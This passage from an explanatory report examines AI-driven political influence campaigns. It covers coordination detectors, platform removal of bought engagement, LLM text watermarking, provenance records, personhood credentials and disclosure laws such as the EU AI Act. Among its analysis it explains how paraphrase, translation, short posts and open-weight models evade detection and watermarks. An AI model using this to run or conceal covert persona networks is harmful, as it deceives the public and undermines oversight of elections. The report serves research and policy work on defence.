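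A search for identical text found every campaign that copied posts across channels, but when each channel posted its own paraphrase, the search's AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53, about the level of guessing. Comparing words and short phrases worked better, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, as long as the claims contained distinctive names. This method did worse on small campaigns and vague rumors.

Rewording did not affect the other signals. Timing still identified channels that posted within five minutes of each other, with an AUC of at least 0.95, and shared links also remained effective. These two signals help only against campaigns whose channels post together or promote the same website. Similarity of meaning was the most dependable signal, scoring 1.00 against every campaign with four posts per channel per day, including those in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

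Quiet campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel carried one vague post per day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, even though the AUC for meaning was still 0.87 to 0.94.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared channels of different sizes by dividing the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two channels' totals. Two channels with 20 posts each and 4 matches score 0.20, while two news channels with 400 posts each and 12 matches score 0.03. Without this correction, large news channels looked more suspicious than the campaigns because they covered the same events.

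Detection may also get harder as ordinary people use LLMs more. In a second test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed their campaigns in a simulated Telegram where LLMs ran most of the ordinary channels too. Those channels were about 40 times as similar in meaning as the real ones, and none of the detectors worked. Real users who get help from chatbots are far more varied than one model running 100 channels, so the result suggests that detection could get harder, but not by how much.

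### The May 2026 study of synthetic narratives

The same two researchers had tried to measure coordination without any labeled campaigns. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, analyzed 353,223 posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities. The data covered six periods of political news between 2023 and 2026, such as the war in Ukraine and a NATO summit. They scored each source on four signals:

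Score = ¼ × (similarity of meaning + burstiness + phrases shared with other channels − variety of vocabulary)

Burstiness measures whether posts come in rushes. It equals (s − m) ÷ (s + m), where m is the average gap between posts and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular posting scores −1, and posting in sudden spikes scores close to 1. Antonakaki and Ioannidis rescaled each signal to run from 0 to 1, so the total could range from −0.25 to 0.75.

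Intel Slava, a pro-Russian channel, ranked first in four of the six periods, with scores of 0.45 to 0.60. Rybar, also pro-Russian, ranked last among the Telegram channels in every period, although its posts were usually the most similar in meaning. Rybar publishes in Russian, so it shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels, and Russian word endings made its vocabulary look more varied.

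The Telegram channel with known ties to covert AI-written posts, in OpenAI's "Fish Food" case, got the lowest rating on Telegram, which counts against the score. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had no labeled examples, so they could not calculate how often the score was right. They checked instead whether the rankings stayed stable from one event to another, but a stable ranking may only reflect a channel's usual style. One Reddit community devoted to military analysis scored high on similarity of meaning because its members use the same specialist terms.

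The method also compares public channels and communities, not fake accounts, and cannot show that an LLM wrote anything. It is most useful for showing that a single signal can mislead, and it is weak evidence that any of these sources coordinated.

### Pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The firm, a US government contractor, used machine learning and human analysts to look for accounts that shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content, declared no government affiliation, and either posted automatically or misrepresented who ran them. It found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country every year.

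These accounts halved their output on X over the period. They posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones fell silent for a long stretch each day, as a person does when sleeping. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. The typical pro-Russian account used six languages in 2026, up from two in 2024, an increase Two Six attributes to probable AI translation.

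The typical account got only one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post. These accounts wrote much of what the others repeated.

Two Six's models labeled accounts with an average precision of 86 percent and an average recall of 83 percent, so about 14 of every 100 accounts they flagged did not fit the definition, and they missed about 17 of every 100 that did. The firm also left out accounts that existed to spread a single story and those that never mentioned Russia, China or Ukraine. Its search therefore excluded disposable accounts, which weakens its finding that operators are not creating many new accounts.

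Another possible explanation for the fall in output is that X became better at removing the accounts that posted most. The remaining accounts would then post less on average even if no operator had changed tactics.

### What platforms did about bought engagement

Researchers can test a platform's enforcement by buying fake activity and watching what happens to it. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) did this in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Between September and November 2025 they published 126 nonpolitical posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, then bought engagement from ten sellers. They received followers, 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 accounts.

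The reported price is €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. The same figure is also reported as the total for a separate test with advertisements, so the cost of the whole experiment is unclear.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement removed after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
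| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% (the researchers give both) |

On average, platforms removed 50 percent of the fake accounts, up from 13 percent in 2024. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place, so readers still saw inflated numbers.

Reporting accounts had little effect. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the remaining accounts, Facebook removed nearly a quarter, while X and VKontakte removed about 2 percent. TikTok cleaned up the posts the researchers showed it but not the others.

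Sellers use these cheap accounts for many customers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long a carefully maintained persona would survive. This sharing also makes coordination harder to detect, because two campaigns amplified by the same accounts may have only a supplier in common. Some of the bots in the experiment also promoted political content, including posts against Joe Biden on X and against Donald Trump on Bluesky.

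### Activists who coordinate openly

Coordinated accounts can belong to real people who state their own views, as when a union sends its members a hashtag and asks them all to post at noon. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found some of the patterns of state-run campaigns in ordinary political communities. It recommends treating coordination as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no classifier can count too many accounts as part of a disinformation campaign.

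False positives can also fall mainly on one political group. In the *TeleTwin* tests, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the meaning-based detector to catch 80 percent of the channels in a quiet campaign. It then wrongly flagged 27 percent of the real channels aligned with Iran, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. During the war with Iran, a detector based on shared words flagged 62.5 percent of the Israeli channels and 8 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The choice of detector clearly affected which side was flagged more, although the exact percentages mean little because there were only eight Israeli channels.

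People persuaded by a campaign are also hard to distinguish from the campaign's own accounts. In the simulation, some ordinary channels repeated a planted claim in their own words, and several of them were among the false positives.

Real activists also act together, and removing them for it would silence the kind of public opinion that astroturfing imitates. Reviewers therefore need to ask whether the accounts hide something. A union member has a history, real acquaintances and an organization that acknowledges the campaign. Twenty self-described nurses who all joined on the same day and never mention a hospital are harder to explain.

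### Less data for researchers, more information on profiles

Outside investigators can make these comparisons only if they can collect posts in bulk. Antonakaki and Ioannidis left X out of their May 2026 study because of limits on access. Reddit's public search did not reliably return posts more than about six months old, and four of the six events they studied had no Reddit data. Telegram is easier to collect from but publishes no data on the accounts it removes.

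Platforms' own reports are uneven. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that TikTok published the most detail, including descriptions of covert influence operations. X's latest report covered 2024. Meta gave figures on fake accounts for Facebook but not Instagram, and YouTube and Bluesky published only partial annual numbers. When a platform reports few campaigns, outsiders often cannot tell whether it has few or is not looking for them.

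X did give users one new piece of information. In November 2025 it began to show on each profile the country or region from which the account seemed to operate. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X placed half of them there and the other half abroad. The researchers compared how each group's activity changed:

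Effect = change among mismatched accounts − change among matched accounts

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a busy week of news. Over the next 14 weeks, the display caused mismatched accounts to post 13.1 percent less. The reduction was largest for accounts in Africa (29.2 percent) and Asia (24.4 percent). The display had no clear effect on accounts in Europe, where more of the owners may be Americans who had moved there.

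Engagement per post stayed about the same, so readers showed no detectable response. X shows the location on the profile page, not beside each post, so many readers probably never saw it. The mismatched accounts posted more about cryptocurrency and scams than the others but did not lean further left or right. Chuai and colleagues conclude that these accounts look at least as much like fraud as foreign influence. A location display also does not help against domestic operators. If the accounts that Two Six tracked reacted similarly, the display would explain only a small part of the halving in their output.

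### Cuts to US government monitoring

The US government also reduced its work on foreign influence. According to the consultancy Oxford Analytica, funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center lapsed in December 2024, and its successor office closed in April 2025. The Director of National Intelligence then ordered cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, and other intelligence offices would take over its remaining work.

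The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had run a war room for every federal election since 2018, where it exchanged intelligence with state and local officials and warned the public about foreign disinformation. It would be largely absent from the November 2026 midterms, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut CISA's budget by another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs. Thousands of election security workers have been cut across the government, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*.

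Some of these employees protected voting systems and had little to do with social media. But the government can supply evidence that outside researchers lack, such as intelligence about who pays for a network, and it used to pass warnings between states and companies. Sources told DiMolfetta in October 2026 that this cooperation had weakened (*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, 2026). If investigators expose fewer foreign networks in 2026 than in 2024, that may be partly because fewer people were looking and they had less data.

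## Watermarks, provenance records and disclosure rules

Text detectors and account analysis rely on traces that operators leave by accident. A company that runs a chatbot can also deliberately add a watermark, a statistical pattern placed in the text during generation so that software can recognize it later. Lawmakers can require watermarks, or require people who publish AI text to disclose that AI wrote it.

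### How a watermark gets into the wording

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that researchers still use as a standard example. It changes how the software picks each token:

1. The software uses a secret key and the previous token to start a random number generator.
2. The generator sorts the vocabulary into a "green" list, which holds a share g of all tokens, and a "red" list, which holds the rest.
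3. The software makes green tokens more likely and then draws the next token as usual.

In the earlier example, "The minister stopped the price" is followed by "hike" with a probability of 50 percent, "increase" with 30 percent and "rise" with 15 percent. At the strength Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, the watermark multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If "increase" and "rise" are green and everything else is red, the probability of "increase" goes up to 57 percent and "rise" to 29 percent, while "hike" falls to 13 percent. A reader doesn't notice the change because all three words fit the sentence.

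Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. If G is the number of green tokens and T the number of all tokens, the test is:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

A writer who doesn't know the lists will use about gT green tokens by chance. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the text's green-token count is above that number. A threshold of 4 would mistakenly flag about 3 in 100,000 human texts. The table shows the z-scores when g is 0.5.

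| Length in tokens | z if 70% are green | z if 80% are green |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 60 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 5.7 | 8.5 |

In the researchers' own test, texts of 200 tokens were about 80 percent green on average, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of them. With the same threshold of z = 4, it would miss a 40-token post that was 70 percent green. A ten-word comment of the kind "High Five" requested has roughly 13 tokens, so z would be only 3.6 even if every token were green. No text under 16 tokens can reach the threshold when g is 0.5.

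Predictable wording also weakens the mark. After "Barack", a model will almost always write "Obama", whichever list the word is on, so the token adds no evidence. Most of the texts the detector missed contained passages the model had memorized. A person who repeats a slogan many times could also be mistaken for a machine if the slogan happens to contain green tokens, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase once.

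For longer texts, the watermark has a large advantage over ordinary detectors because its false positive rate can be calculated mathematically and does not depend on how plainly somebody writes. Suppose a platform has a million long human posts and 1,000 long watermarked ones. The test would wrongly flag about 30 human posts and catch about 984 AI posts, so 97 percent of its flags would be correct. For the good detector in the earlier example, 8.7 percent of flags were correct when AI posts were equally rare.

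An investigator can also test an account's posts together. Twenty 40-token posts, each with 70 percent green tokens, give 800 tokens and a z-score of 11.3. The result would show only that somebody used a particular company's chatbot for much of the account's writing.

### SynthID-Text and the watermarks now in use

Google's SynthID-Text also relies on a key and the preceding tokens, but it chooses among tokens that the model has already drawn. In the simplest version, the model draws two candidates for the next token. The key gives each possible token a random score of 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher score is kept, with ties settled at random. The full method runs several rounds, like a knockout tournament, with new scores in each round. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have higher scores than expected by chance.

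This can leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average. If "hike" has a probability of 60 percent and "rise" 40 percent, the two draws differ 48 percent of the time. Across all possible keys, each word wins half of those contests. "Hike" therefore comes out 36 + 24 = 60 percent of the time, exactly as before. After one round, the average score of the chosen token is:

Average score = ½ + ¼ × chance that the two draws differ

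That gives an average of 0.62 in this example, compared with 0.5 for human text. If "hike" had a probability of 95 percent, the average would be only 0.52. SynthID-Text therefore also needs text in which more than one word was likely to come next.

According to a summary by Nature Asia, the watermark was easier to detect than earlier ones in tests on several publicly available models. Google also compared ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in the mode that preserves the model's probabilities. A second mode strengthens the watermark but slightly reduces quality. These results address the concern that watermarks make writing worse, but they provide little evidence about posts as short as 40 tokens.

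Google built its text watermark, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbots in 2024 and made the method available to other developers (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). Google DeepMind (2024) said that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet". Other large companies followed when European law required it. Anthropic began watermarking Claude's output worldwide in August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026).

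OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". The company is giving researchers access to its detector first. Byrne (2026) reported on December 2, in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that the public still lacked effective tools for checking text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and former OpenAI researcher, told Byrne he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" about the tools.

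### What a watermark cannot survive

Light editing does little damage to the watermark in a long text. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, changing 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most harmful way possible still leaves a z-score of about 6.3. Paraphrasing does more damage because a second model or a person chooses most of the words again without the key. Translation replaces every token, so an immigrant who drafts a post with a chatbot and then translates it would remove the watermark without meaning to.

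Open-weight models are a more basic limit on watermarking. The software that selects the tokens usually adds the watermark, and people who run a model on their own computers control that software, so they can remove it. A developer can try to train the watermark into the model itself, but users can train the model further, which may erase it. The Chinese police-linked unit that experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen would not have needed to defeat an American company's watermark.

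Each company also has its own key, so a negative result from Google's detector doesn't show whether Claude wrote the post. If a post is checked against 20 companies' detectors, each with a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the total rate is still low, but it rises from 30 false flags per million human posts to about 600.

### Signed provenance records

A provenance record is signed information, attached to content, about where the content came from and how it was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A program that makes a picture computes a short code, called a hash, from the file. It puts the hash in a record with facts such as the program's name and the date, then signs the record with a private key. Other software can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes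 the picture or the record, the check fails.

A provenance record can prove more than a watermark, since it may identify the program, the time and the edits. However, the record has to stay with the text. A PDF or Word document can hold one, but pasting a paragraph into a reply box transfers only the characters. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) acknowledges that such "free-form text" cannot carry this data, and calls only for a watermark. A missing record does not show whether a person or an AI wrote a post, because nearly all human-written posts lack one too.

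The code also mentions logging, in which a company keeps copies of its chatbot's output to check texts against later. Logging could in principle identify a ten-word comment, which is too short to watermark. But the company would have to store what millions of people write, and a comment such as "I completely agree with the senator" would match many innocent users. The code makes logging optional and requires companies that use it to give users control over what is kept and for how long.

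### Proof that a person runs the account

Watermarks and provenance records concern how a text was made, but readers of political replies often need to know whether 20 accounts belong to 20 different people.

Personhood credentials are a proposed way to limit how many accounts one person can open on a platform. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that somebody is a real person and gives each person only one credential. When the person opens an account, cryptography lets them prove to the platform that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The platform can limit each credential to one account, and two platforms cannot tell that their accounts belong to the same person. People could still write under false names. An operator with 1,000 personas on one platform would need credentials from 1,000 people.

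The operator could rent credentials. Phone verification for 1,000 X accounts costs about $100 at the prices given earlier. If a rented credential cost $20 (an invented figure), verifying the same accounts would cost $20,000. That price would stop some small operators but few governments. Credentials also wouldn't stop a real person from pasting in a client's AI-written posts for money.

Credentials that prove a user is human put ordinary users' privacy at risk, because the issuer has to check identity papers or something like an iris scan, and a careless or hostile issuer could keep that information. People without papers could lose access to political discussion, and a government that issues the credentials could refuse them to dissidents. The cryptography keeps platforms from linking a person's accounts, but it can't stop an issuer from denying someone a credential. Several independent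 issuers would reduce that power, though they would also let some people collect more than one credential.

### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the broadest disclosure law that covers text. It has applied since August 2, 2026. An amending law gave companies whose systems were already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks, as explained in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The article places separate duties on the companies that provide AI systems and on the organizations that use them:

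- Providers of systems that talk directly with people must design them to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text must mark it in a way that software can detect.
- Professional users, whom the law calls deployers, must visibly label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need no label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

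In practice, short posts fall largely outside the marking duty. The code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking because current methods are too unreliable below that length. Nearly every reply in the exposed campaigns was shorter than that. Signing the code is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organizations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories must provide free detection tools but may limit text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers. Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their detectors work together.

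The visible label requirement has no such minimum length. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count politics as a matter of public interest and treat both opinions and facts as information for the public. They exclude only short texts that communicate no real knowledge, opinion or fact. A party that publishes an unreviewed 30-word AI post about bus fares must therefore label it, even though the chatbot's maker did not have to watermark it.

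The exception for reviewed text requires the reviewer to examine the substance and check the facts, not just the spelling. The publisher should also make the contact details of the responsible person or organization easy to find. An honest campaign can meet these conditions and publish AI-written posts without a label, but a covert operator can't name the responsible party without exposing the operation.

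Private individuals have no duty to label. heise online's *AI Transparency* reports that a draft of the guidelines would have required labels on privately made content that could influence political opinion once it was shared on social platforms. The final version instead places deepfakes that individuals make and share on social media in a personal capacity outside the law's scope. This protects ordinary users, but it also gives people running influence operations an obvious reason to pose as private individuals.

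Article 50 would give the parties in the exposed campaigns different duties. The French agency LKM Company would count as a deployer and would have to label its unreviewed political articles. A client who ordered the work without deciding how the agency used AI would not count as a deployer. An operator who connects a model to 100 accounts and lets it answer people would probably be a provider, since the guidelines list AI bots on social networks among the systems that must be disclosed as AI. That disclosure duty does not apply if a person copies the same replies from a chatbot and posts them by hand. Platforms that merely carry the posts have no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

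The law also covers foreign operators if they foresee that people in the EU will see their text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, somebody has to identify the operator first, and a contractor in St. Petersburg has little reason to pay. The law is easier to enforce against agencies with a European office and chatbot makers that want European customers.

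The rules only partly cover open-weight models. An open-source AI system must comply, but the guidelines exempt developers who release only a model for others to build into systems. Whoever builds a system from that model takes on the duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

### Political advertising, bots and platforms

Most other rules apply when somebody paid for a message, automated an account or works for a foreign government, whether or not AI wrote the text.

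| Rule | Who must disclose | Whether it covers a short political post | How it could reach a covert foreign operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU political advertising regulation, in full effect since October 2025 | Sponsors, advertising firms and publishers | Yes, if it is part of paid or organized political advertising; personal opinions are exempt | Firms may not serve most foreign sponsors in the three months before an election |
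| California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive people in California in order to sell something or influence a vote | Yes, if the account is almost wholly automated | State lawyers could sue an operator they can identify |
| US federal election law | Mainly those who pay for political ads | Usually not, if nobody paid to place or promote it | Foreign nationals may not spend money on US elections |
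| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | People who do political work in the United States for a foreign client | Yes, if it is part of that work | Prosecutors can charge a local agent who fails to register |

The European advertising regulation requires a label naming the sponsor, which gives readers more information than an AI label would. But the rule works only if someone admits or discovers that a post is advertising. A hidden network presents its posts as personal opinions, which the regulation exempts.

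California's law requires less. An operator can comply by stating clearly that the account is a bot, without giving a name, and platforms have no duty to find the bots. The law does not cover an account whose owner pastes in chatbot text by hand, because a person still runs it. It probably would not cover "Data Center Bandwagon" either, which attacked data centers without asking anyone to vote.

California also passed two laws in 2024 to restrict deceptive election content directly. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive material, and AB 2839 banned people from distributing it near an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, challenged both laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' content, and AB 2839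 because it violated the First Amendment. Both laws concerned manipulated images, audio and video, so neither would have covered a text-only reply.

Federal law has no general requirement to label AI-written political text. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write special rules for AI, saying that an existing ban on fraudulently speaking in another candidate's name applies regardless of the technology. The government has used other powers against foreign networks. When it disrupted the Russia-linked bot farm on X in 2024, it seized two internet domains that the operators had used to register the accounts. The 2018 indictment of Internet Research Agency staff exposed their methods but could not bring the staff to court from Russia.

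Platforms' AI labels also apply mostly to media. Rules that Meta, TikTok and YouTube introduced in 2023 and 2024 require users to label realistic AI-made video and audio, and TikTok's also cover images, but none of them require a label on AI-written comments. X lets owners of automated accounts add a label naming the account that runs them. The platforms' bans on fake accounts and coordinated inauthentic behavior are a greater threat to covert networks than the labeling rules. These bans apply to foreign operators and require no proof that an AI wrote anything.

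### Free speech and anonymity

American courts have long protected anonymous political writing. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in a case about a woman who had handed out leaflets opposing a school tax. A rule that made people identify themselves before posting about politics would raise the same problem. It would also endanger whistleblowers, and dissidents whose governments read their posts.

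Defenders of bot disclosure reply that it does not require a name. The label "This account is automated" does not identify the owner, and California's law applies only when the owner intends to deceive. This seems a good answer for automated accounts, but it works less well for people, because proving that an account belongs to a person requires showing some evidence to a credential issuer, even if the platform never sees it.

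Another objection is that mandatory AI labels force people to attach a statement to lawful speech, and that the statement may mislead. A deaf writer, an immigrant who needs help with English and an operator running 200 personas would all have the same label. Readers tend to think less of people who use AI, so the honest writers could lose their audience. The AI Act partly addresses this by exempting private individuals and software that only assists with standard editing. A duty that applied to everyone would be much harder to defend, especially since labels have done little to make arguments less persuasive in experiments.

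Two Supreme Court cases on foreign propaganda suggest that courts are more likely to uphold a rule that reveals a foreign sponsor than one that removes the sponsor's posts. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court held that Americans may receive foreign political mail without having to ask the post office for it. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), it let the government keep classifying certain foreign films as "political propaganda", partly because people could still show the films and add their own explanations.

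Critics also say that disclosure rules burden only people who obey them. Labels are indeed an unreliable source of information for readers, because covert operators will lie and even candidates who weren't trying to hide a network seldom disclosed AI use. But a violation can still give a regulator grounds to investigate an agency's contracts and payments, which may reveal the client when the posts do not. Officials could misuse the same power to identify their critics. A legislature can limit that risk by requiring evidence of deception from the account or the money before an investigation starts, and by not accepting a text detector's score as sufficient evidence.
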